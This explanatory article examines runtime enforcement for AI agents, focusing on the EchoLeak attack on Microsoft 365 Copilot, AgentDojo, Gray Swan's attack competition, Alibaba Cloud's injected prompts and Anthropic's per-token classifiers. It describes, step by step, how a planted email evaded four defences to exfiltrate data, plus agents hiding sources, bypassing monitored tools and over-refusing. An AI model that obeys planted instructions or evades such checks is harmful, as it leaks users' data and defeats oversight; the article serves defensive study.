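# How attacks, changed inputs and emergent behaviour push deployed AI systems away from what their designers intended

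## What was intended, what changes in use, and what counts as a step

An AI system's developers decide how it should behave, train it towards that behaviour and test it before release. In use, conditions arise that the tests did not cover. Some people try to manipulate the system, its inputs come to differ from its training data, and it sometimes does things nobody planned. Companies and researchers have responded with runtime enforcement, which means checking a running system against a policy and blocking or changing whatever breaks it. A policy here is a rule precise enough that a breach is recognisable. Some of these companies and researchers think every step the system takes must be checked.

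Much of this debate concerns language models, which produce text one small piece at a time, and agents, language models that work in a loop and can use tools such as email or a command line. The same problems arise in older kinds of machine learning, including software that recognises road signs for a self-driving car.

### Where designers write down what they intend

Intended behaviour is what the designers specified, trained and tested a system to do before release. For the best-known language models, part of it is public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that instructions carry different levels of authority, so some of OpenAI's rules hold whatever a user asks, while others are defaults that a user can change. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a looser approach. *Claude's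 Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, mostly describes values and considerations for the model to weigh, and keeps absolute prohibitions to a minimum.

Both companies concede that their models do not fully match these documents. OpenAI gives four reasons. Training lags behind changes to the text and sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with it. No training process covers every situation that arises once millions of people use a product. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, which nobody notices until the situation changes.

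A company or developer can also state its intentions in a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. According to the law and policy publication Lawfare, system prompts mostly settle tone and general conduct, while a constitution should also guide a model through situations its writers did not foresee, provided the training works. A system prompt is only text that the model reads. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an instruction never to email customer data makes such an email less likely, but does not stop the email if the model produces it anyway.

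Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions acceptably in tests before release. That result describes only those 1,000 questions. Applying it to next year's users assumes that their questions will resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that nobody has good grounds for a precise version of this assumption for open-ended chat, because a user's next message depends on the model's last answer, the interface and what the user is trying to do. The assumption is better supported for a narrow task, such as sorting one insurer's claim forms.

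Safety engineers have long worked with this limit by defining an operational design domain, the only range of conditions for which they claim a system is safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Using the detector on Chinese signs takes it outside the domain its makers specified, but it can also fail inside that domain. It may miss a rare European sign because the training data held only a few pictures of it. It may also miss a sign because the developers tuned training for the best overall score and the model never learned that particular one.

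### One turn of an agent's loop

The software around a language model, often called the harness, does much of an agent's work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which files the agent may change, and finally the user's request. It sends this to the model, and the text becomes tokens, each a word or piece of a word represented by a number. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it.

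The output is either a reply to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call. A tool call is a request to act on the outside world, for instance by listing the files in a folder. The model cannot list the files itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the context and calls the model again with the longer text.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers, follows one request through this cycle. A user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in a piece of software. On the first call the model asks to run the tests, and three fail. On the second it asks to read two files. On the third it asks to edit one of the files and rerun the tests, which now pass. On the fourth it reports success without asking for a tool call, so the agent stops. Longer jobs follow the same pattern, and according to Bolin a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

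Developers can add a check between the model's request for a tool call and the harness's execution of it. Anthropic's kit lets them intercept the call and alter or block it. If they block it, the refusal goes into the context like any other result, and Anthropic notes that Claude then typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot continue. A block is therefore also a new input, and the agent may respond to it in a way that whoever wrote the rule never considered.

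Throughout all this, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. They determine how the model turns a context into a next token, by computing P(next token | context; W), where W stands for the weights. But the context grows with every message and tool result. Codex replaces it with a condensed version when it gets too long, and by the two-hundredth tool call an agent is working from text that no tester has seen.

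How much can a changed context do? Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied the transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times over. They showed that running a block with some context gives mathematically the same output as running it without that context but with slightly different weights:

f(context, x; W) = f(x; W + ΔW), where ΔW depends on the context.

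The block computes as if it had been retrained a little, although nobody has updated anything, and the change lasts only as long as the context is there. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation of why models can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured the effect on behaviour. They asked a model a question, had it debate another model or read long texts, and then asked the question again. They also gave models tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a position. No part of the experiments involved an attempt to deceive the models. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. Both models' tool choices shifted in about 40% of cases. Reading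 had less effect, although Grok 4's stated political positions still shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read political texts.

These are 2025 models, and the percentages probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, since the researchers chose safety questions on which one model complied and another refused. Answers to such borderline questions change easily. The gap between words and actions is harder to dismiss. Claude Sonnet 4's choice of tools shifted much more than its stated views did, and testing only its stated views would not have revealed that.

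### Three conditions that change what a system does

A runtime condition is anything about the inputs, surroundings or state of a system in use that can alter its behaviour. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing agents, lists five factors that together produce an agent's behaviour: weights, system prompt, user input, retrieved documents and tool outputs. Designers control the weights and system prompt, but other people influence the rest.

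An adversarial input is one designed to cause unintended behaviour. With language models, it usually takes one of two forms. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break its own rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads and follows, and the user may be innocent. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that opens a support ticket containing planted instructions and then discloses account data. Opening tickets and answering questions about accounts are both part of the agent's job.

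Attackers adapt, which sets this condition apart from the other two. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of research on defences, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that defences tuned to a fixed set of attacks are often less effective against new ones. A check that catches nearly all accidental errors may do much worse against a person who can try again after each failure.

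Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it meets in use. Nobody has to intend it. Write X for the input and Y for the right answer. The situations a system meets then have a joint probability that splits in two:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X).

The second factor, P(X), describes how often each kind of input occurs. It changes when a camera system trained on daytime pictures is used at night, an example from Hodge and colleagues. Pedestrians look different in the night pictures but should still be labelled as pedestrians. The first factor, P(Y | X), describes which answer is right for a given input, and it can change even if the inputs look the same as before. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates both changes with software that sets traffic lights from the number of vehicles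 in each lane. If traffic volume grows, the software receives counts that were rare in training, so P(X) has changed. If drivers' routes change, the same count may lead to a quite different queue five minutes later, so the right setting for the lights changes too.

Software that compares incoming data with the training data may notice night-time pictures or unusual traffic counts. It cannot detect a pure change in P(Y | X), because the inputs look normal and the problem shows only in the outcomes, usually later. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), on software that estimates what students know, calls this perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what the model learned to estimate.

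Emergent behaviour is the least settled of the three terms. In one common sense, it means abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Jason Wei and colleagues gave this definition in 2022, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) follows it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. They also report a dispute about how sudden such jumps are. Some of the same abilities improve gradually when scored on a more continuous scale, though some researchers doubt that this holds generally. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the term for something stricter, the formation of new and simpler internal representations.

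In the other common sense, emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody planned. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an office agent that is allowed to send email only through a monitored tool but, while writing code for an unrelated task, writes a small function that sends email directly. They add that most business agents in service when they wrote could not run code so freely. This second sense matters more for runtime checks. A model does not grow while it is in use, so an ability that came with scale was already there during testing, even if no one looked for it. But unplanned behaviour may depend on a particular sequence of events that first occurs months after release.

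The conditions can also combine. A shop might train an assistant to refuse refunds above $500, using only examples in dollars. The assistant may instead learn to refuse when it sees a dollar sign next to a large number, and it will still pass every test in dollars. When the shop opens a branch in Japan and requests arrive in yen, the assistant approves refunds of any size. The failure requires both the unplanned habit and the change in inputs. This is an example of OpenAI's fourth reason, the right output for an unintended reason. A customer who noticed the flaw and deliberately asked in yen would add the adversarial condition.

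### What "every inference step" can mean

An inference step is one unit of a model's running, and people who call for checks at every step have different units in mind.

The smallest step is the token. A classifier, a model trained to sort material into allowed and not allowed, can check an answer as it is generated and cut it off mid-sentence. Next is the model call, one complete pass from context to finished output. A check at this level covers the full input, the full output, or both. The largest step is the action. A check at this level examines a tool call after the model requests it and before the harness carries it out. Anthropic's example of the failing tests had four model calls and five actions, counting the reading of two files as two actions. It would have had far more tokens, since every word and line of code adds some.

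*Sapien* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions. A language model first writes a policy for the task, seeing only the user's request and the tool descriptions. Every proposed tool call must then pass this fixed policy. For example, a rule might allow a payment only if it matches an earlier transaction record. An attacker might falsify the record but can't change the rule, because the model that wrote it read nothing the attacker could alter. The design assumes that no tool call can bypass the check. The email-sending function above would have bypassed it if the agent had run the function outside the harness's control.

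*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* makes the general argument for checking actions. A model's reasoning is opaque, whereas an action is a definite request that software can inspect and that must pass through a tool to have any effect. But much harm involves no tool. A chatbot that explains to someone how to hurt themselves has taken no action in this sense, and only a check on tokens or whole outputs could stop it. For systems that are not language models, there are fewer options for what counts as a step. Traffic-light software produces no tokens, so a step is either one calculation or one change of the lights.

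Checks on actions also differ in how much of the action history they take into account. Reading a customer database and emailing someone outside the company are each harmless, but doing the first and then the second may be a leak. Kaptein and colleagues base their case on this example, in which a check that evaluates each action alone will allow both. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also argues that checks on single actions are necessary but that some rules concern the order of events.

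### The claim and its rivals

The claim under test is that policies must be enforced at every inference step. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) makes a strong version of this claim, that every component must operate under machine-readable rules and every action request must be checked before execution. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) argue in *MI9* that because agents behave unexpectedly while they work, designers cannot anticipate many of the risks. Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, adds that small errors compound over a long task, and that people can use a log to understand a failure afterwards but not to undo it.

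Kaptein and colleagues give the fullest argument for checking agents while they run. An agent chooses its tools and their order as it goes, so it may take a different path each time it is given the same task, and there is no single behaviour to verify in advance. If a rule concerns the path, the check has to run as the agent works and consider both what it has already done and what it proposes to do next.

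That argument seems right, but it doesn't justify "every step". To catch the leak in the database example, something has to record the database read, but only the email has to wait for a decision. The argument doesn't cover tokens. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is also a conceptual paper without experiments, and Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,000 synthetic scenarios, using records of agent activity generated by a language model. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), which is sympathetic to runtime rules, warns that a rule in the wrong place is a design failure even if it executes correctly.

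The claim also assumes that whoever runs the system wants the checks to work. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on models in use and found that fifteen already rely on commercial technology. None of the twenty was adequate against a state running a model for its own ends, and anyone able to retrain a model could remove the safeguards inside it.

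A rival approach is to train the model to behave well everywhere. Askell and Carlsmith argue that rules often fail to anticipate situations, while good judgement can adapt to new ones. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes Anthropic's approach as a bet that teaching models to reason about values, and not only to follow guardrails, will be safer and more durable than rushing to release products. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate, so it keeps some hard rules.

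Another is to limit what the system can reach. An agent without permission to send email cannot leak anything by email, however thoroughly someone has manipulated it, and enforcing this restriction doesn't require judging individual messages. But the restriction also blocks all legitimate email, and an agent that needs both the database and the email tool for its work still has the access required to leak data.

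The third is to check only consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, often by asking a person to approve them. This leaves most of the agent's work uninterrupted. Kaptein and colleagues object that the agent's earlier steps may already include a violation by the time a request reaches a reviewer, and that reviewers with too many requests will start to approve them unread.

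Few people hold only one of these views. OpenAI says it believes in several layers of defence, and Kaptein and colleagues think every organisation should keep prompts, access limits and filters alongside the checks they propose. The disagreement is over how much one more check adds to those already in place. Each check takes time and computing power, and each sometimes blocks something the policy allows. These false stops add up over a long task.

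## Hidden instructions in an email: Microsoft 365 Copilot and tests of AI agents

Researchers at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, used a single email to get past all of the several checks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and made it public on June 11 under the name EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of security flaws. The researchers' step-by-step account shows where each check failed.

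### What Copilot was meant to do

Copilot is a chat assistant inside Microsoft's office software. An employee might ask it to summarise recent emails or find information about a project. Before the language model answers, a search program looks through the employee's mailbox, files and chats, as well as the company's internal websites, and puts the results that seem relevant into the model's context. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer questions about documents that were never in its training data.

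Copilot draws on material that the employee is allowed to read, and it is supposed to show the answer only to that employee. Outsiders cannot open it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, that more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024.

But anyone can send an employee an email, and the search covers the employee's mailbox. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account of how they got their email into the model's context. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, but such programs often represent each passage as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages on similar subjects, and fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. The researchers wrote a long email that touched on many ordinary office subjects, and Copilot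 retrieved it when they asked about various topics. No access rule prevented this, since employees may read their own mail.

### Why the model could not tell data from instructions

The model receives the retrieved passages and the employee's question as one sequence of tokens. Some tokens came from the employee and some from a stranger, and the only way to mark the difference is to add more tokens. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal means of separating instructions from data. Older software often does. For example, a database can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so that it never runs the name as a command.

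Developers also train models to follow instructions in plain language, which makes them useful and exposes them to this attack. Microsoft (2025) describes a partial remedy called Spotlighting. In one version, software inserts a special character between the words of an outside document, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to obey text marked this way. Microsoft classes this as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to work but cannot rule it out. A deterministic defence rules out a particular attack whatever the model produces.

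If a supplier emails that a delivery will arrive on Thursday, Copilot's answer about deliveries should change, so training the model to ignore all outside text would defeat the purpose of reading it. According to Ravia, an outside email may inform an answer but should not be able to direct the model to the company's confidential material. Aim Security calls a breach of this rule an "LLM scope violation". The rule reflects an old security principle that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires.

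### How the email got past four defences

The first defence was a classifier that checked incoming text for planted instructions before it reached the model. The researchers worded their email as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia concedes that such an email is inherently hard to detect. Most ordinary office email also asks the recipient to do something.

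Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack had to extract data through its answers. The researchers' email led the model to include an outside web address with confidential details written into it. When a browser opens such an address, the server receives all of it, including those details. Microsoft had a second defence, a filter that removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing a link.

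At that stage the employee would still have had to click. The researchers therefore had the model present the address as the location of an image, because browsers load images automatically. The third defence was a list of sites from which the page allowed the browser to load images. The researchers' server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request was. The browser contacted that service, which then contacted the researchers' server and delivered the data.

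Copilot also normally cites the documents it used for an answer, and a citation of the email might have alerted the employee. The planted text included an instruction not to mention the email, and the model followed it. The employee would have seen an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image.

The email could have exposed anything in the model's context: the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched for the question, and details such as the names of the user and the company. It gave no access to the whole company archive at once. The leaked material would have depended on what the employee asked. For example, a question about a planned merger would have led Copilot to fetch the merger papers, which the email could then have exposed.

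### Microsoft's response

According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, repairs began by April 2025 and Microsoft deployed the full fix in May, about four months after the report. GCVE, a database that reproduces official CVE records, lists the flaw as one in an exclusively hosted service, so Microsoft could repair it on its own servers. Microsoft told customers in a notice that it had fully mitigated the problem and that they did not need to do anything. The notice, reproduced in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) on the vulnerability site exploitDog, also lists the flaw as not exploited. Customers can do little to check this themselves, because a successful attack would have left almost nothing for them to notice.

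Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper on attacks that combine several weaknesses. Both ratings assume that the attacker has no account and the victim does nothing.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in Copilot that predates EchoLeak. In that attack, from February 2024, a planted email led Copilot to gather data from the inbox and place it in a link. The user had to click the link for the attack to work, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. In June 2025 researchers reported ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so a company watching its own computers and network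 could have missed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. In 2026 Microsoft disclosed another flaw through which an attacker could extract information from Copilot, and its *CVE-2026-42824* describes this one as fully mitigated too. These fixes have closed particular routes for getting data out, but the model still reads instructions and data as one text.

### AgentDojo: pairing ordinary tasks with an attacker's goals

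These cases show that planted instructions can work in real products, but measuring how often they work requires controlled tests. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs published in 2024, became a commonly used test. It simulates four settings: an office with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and online banking.

Each setting has ordinary user tasks and separate goals for an attacker. In the bank, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The attacker's text sits somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as the file with the bill. The researchers then paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting:

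(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases.

The brackets cover the office, Slack, travel and banking, in that order. In each bracket, the first figure is the number of user tasks and the second is the number of attacker goals. The test has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

After each attack, ordinary program code checks the simulated world to see whether the attack succeeded, for example whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a sufficiently good injection might hijack the judge as well. They also measured how many user tasks the agent completed, with and without an attack, because an agent that refuses everything is secure but useless.

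OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases when the planted text addressed the model and its user by their correct names. If the attacker guessed either name wrong, the rate fell to about 23%. Success rates ranged from 92% in Slack, where attackers controlled much of the text the agent read, to zero for a travel task that required the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email out personal details. More capable models were often easier to attack. Weaker ones sometimes tried to follow the planted instruction but failed.

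The researchers also tried several simple defences on GPT-4o. A classifier that stopped the agent whenever it detected an injection in a tool's output raised so many false alarms that the agent completed noticeably fewer ordinary tasks. A more effective defence made the model choose the tools it needed before reading any outside text and blocked it from using others. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, but in 17% of the test cases the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attacker's. The defence also fails when the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it has read something. Researchers have since used AgentDojo to score systems that block individual tool calls.

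The models are now old, and the attacks were mostly fixed texts. Since real attackers adapt to defences, Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo to let others add new attacks.

### What people achieved in 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition to attack AI agents. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran it with the UK government's AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The organisers set up 44 scenarios with simulated tools and explicit rules, and ran agents built on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by getting agents to leak private data, take forbidden actions, produce prohibited content or adopt goals that conflicted with their rules. They did not know which model they faced, but they could see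 the results of their attacks and try again. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, and human experts heard appeals.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The researchers' main measure is the share of successful sessions, each of which could include several attempts by one participant. Overall, 12.7% of sessions succeeded. The rate was 27.1% for injections in material the agent read and 5.7% for jailbreaks, which participants tried in the chat itself. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. The comparison is rough because the two routes did not cover all the same scenarios, but the choice of scenarios alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

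Every model broke its rules at some point in every type of behaviour tested. The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, some of which had not taken part. With one attack per behaviour, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models broke their rules in close to 100%. These attacks were already known to work, so someone starting from nothing would succeed less often, but the results show that an attack that works on one model readily carries over to others. The researchers also found little consistent relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

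Gray Swan has continued with a series on injection through outside material. It held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection. Participants look for attacks that lead agents to steal private data, destroy files or make payments during tasks such as programming and operating a computer.

### Success rates depend on how often an attacker can try

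Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

A defence that stops 99% of attempts thus fails against a persistent attacker about 63% of the time. Some developers now give attack success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, the test reports released with new models. The table shows results for several of Anthropic's Claude models, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 4.5 dates from 2025 and the others from 2026.

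| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
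| Opus 4.6, programming, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

The tests differ, so only figures from the same test are comparable. A single attack success rate for Opus 4.6 would also hide how much its results varied by setting. No attack succeeded in a restricted programming environment, but most attackers who kept trying succeeded when the model operated a computer through the screen.

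The simple calculation also overestimates how often repeated attacks on Opus 4.5 succeed. If attempts against it had been independent, a 4.7% success rate would have grown to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If attacks never worked in half of the situations and worked 9.4% of the time in the other half, the average success rate would be 4.7%, but a hundred attempts would succeed in only about half of the situations. Repeating an attack therefore reliably exposes a system's weak points but helps less elsewhere than the formula suggests.

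Recent models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. In programming tasks, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8, in a test with 200 attempts per scenario that Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, reported from Anthropic's system card. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios in which it used a web browser. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI said in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection. Its GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate when the attack came directly through chat and a higher one when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

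These tests let the attacker try again after each failure. An outsider who emails a company usually can't see whether an attack failed, but can buy the same product, practise on it, and send only the version that works.

### Alibaba Cloud's messages to its customers' agents

In December 2026, the planted instructions came from a company that customers had good reason to trust. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer who was using an AI agent to make routine queries about servers, databases and bills through the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services. After about an hour, the queries started to fail, and some of the error responses contained a long passage in English addressed to the agent. The passage was a request for information that the queries didn't need: the computer's login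 name and network address, the user's email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, operating instructions and permitted tools.

The developer sent nothing and investigated. A separate program that verified the server's identity received the same response, and the server held a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain. A different program also received the response, but only when its request carried the exact identifying text of the official tool. These results suggest that the response came from the service itself, although all the checks took place on one person's machine and another user could not reproduce the behaviour.

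Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such prompts. It said that the user's frequent requests had triggered them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts. Its explanation is incomplete, because the developer also received the prompt after a single request, although the earlier heavy use may have caused the account to be flagged. The company has not said whether any agent supplied the information, and no evidence has emerged that one did.

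This is evidence that a large company used the technique on paying customers, but not that it worked. Verifying the sender would not have helped, because the sender was genuine. The instructions also came in an error message, which a developer may not think of as outside text.

Microsoft has described another commercial use of hidden instructions. Websites place them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to influence what an assistant later recommends. In Microsoft's invented example, a finance chief presses such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends a particular cloud supplier, and the company commits millions to a contract.

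### Checking the incoming text, the reply and the way out

Microsoft checked text before it reached Copilot's model, but the check failed to stop the EchoLeak email. A better classifier might have caught it, but would have to distinguish malicious requests from the many legitimate ones in office mail, and Copilot's answers would omit any real message it wrongly blocked. If it wrongly flagged one email in a thousand at a company that receives 50,000 a day, Copilot would ignore 50 real emails daily.

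A stricter measure would keep outside emails out of Copilot's context when an employee asks about internal matters. Reddy and Gujral write that this would make EchoLeak fail by design, but in their table of defences they mark it as unable to stop the automatic leak. The first claim seems more plausible, because a model cannot follow instructions that never enter its context, but they ran no experiments to test either. Whether or not the measure worked, it would make Copilot considerably less useful, because much of an employee's work concerns customers and suppliers, and Copilot could not combine their emails with internal files.

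Checking whether a finished reply contains an outside address or image is easier than working out what the author of an email intended. Microsoft's filter did nearly this, but it failed because it did not recognise every way of writing such an address or image. Software can avoid that problem by rebuilding the reply from a short list of permitted elements and discarding everything else. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon closed a similar hole in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links as clickable. With such restrictions, employees lose some useful links.

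The last opportunity to stop the leak came when the browser requested the image. The list of permitted sites was the right kind of defence, but it included a service that forwarded requests to any address. Removing that service from the list, or restricting where it could connect, would have stopped the leak even with the planted email in the context and the data already in the reply. Either change would have disabled little more than some previews and images from outside sites. However, Alibaba Cloud's case shows that a list of permitted destinations is not always enough. An agent that uses Alibaba Cloud must be able to contact its servers, so the list would not stop it from sending private details there. The check would also have to examine what the agent was sending.

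EchoLeak complicates the claim that policies must apply at every inference step. The browser made the request that would have carried the data out, after the model had finished. That request was neither a token nor a model call, and the model made no tool calls that a system could have inspected. One fixed rule in the browser could have prevented the theft without examining any of the model's steps. Microsoft now advises organisations to assume that injection will happen and to design their systems to contain it.

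Containment works less well when the attacker wants to change the agent's answer rather than steal data. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with planted text that makes an agent always recommend that hotel. No data leaves and the reply looks like any other recommendation, so a check on outgoing data would find nothing. Checking the reply itself would require an independent view of which hotel was best. The remaining defences are to check the incoming text, where detection is hardest, or to have the user compare the hotels without the agent's help.

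## Users who try to talk a model out of its rules: classifiers that read every token

The EchoLeak email worked through an employee who had done nothing wrong. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and sees at once whether an attempt has worked. Jailbreaks are easier to defend against in one respect, because the user often wants recognisable text, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and software can look for it while the model is producing it.

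### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests by showing them many examples and adjusting their weights until refusal becomes the likely response to similar requests. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a rule that it consults before answering. Developers hope this tendency carries over to other inputs, and it often does. But a user can type anything, and someone who wants a forbidden answer can keep searching for a jailbreak, a deliberate distribution shift to an input on which the tendency is weak.

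The forbidden knowledge also stays in the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, cite two studies from 2024. One found that a common training method taught a model to avoid producing toxic text without removing what it had learned earlier. The other argued that safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of a reply.

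### From written rules to a score for every token

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic added separate models to check Claude's inputs and outputs. The work starts with a plain-language list of rules that describes permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The researchers call this list a constitution, but it is not the document about Claude's values. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines, and they forbid help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals.

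A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden by the rules. Software translates them, rewords them and recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and contractors supply harmless questions. The researchers train the classifiers on all of this. If a new danger appears, they can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real misuse.

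The input classifier checks the whole prompt before the model answers. The output classifier works at the level of the token. After each token, it estimates

score(T) = P(the whole reply is harmful | tokens 1 to T),

and if the score passes a threshold, the system stops the reply there. Suppose a reply opens with general facts about a chemical and then turns to purifying it. The score stays low through the opening and climbs as the subject changes, and the reply breaks off mid-sentence. The user keeps the general facts.

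Each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the entire reply. The classifier learns to predict that label from every partial version of the reply, so it has to estimate whether the full reply will be harmful. Late in training, the researchers replace the score at each position with the highest score so far, because a system that has stopped a reply cannot undo that decision.

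Chat products display text as the model produces it, so a user could read a harmful recipe before a check on the finished reply caught it. Checking each token lets a company keep this feature instead of making every user wait for the complete reply, although the classifier has less text to judge than it would at the end.

### Five days in February 2025

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in an area. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to find one. No submitted method got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives.

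In one report that had looked like a complete success for the attacker, the output classifier had caught the harmful content, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after detection. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was a worse problem for a product.

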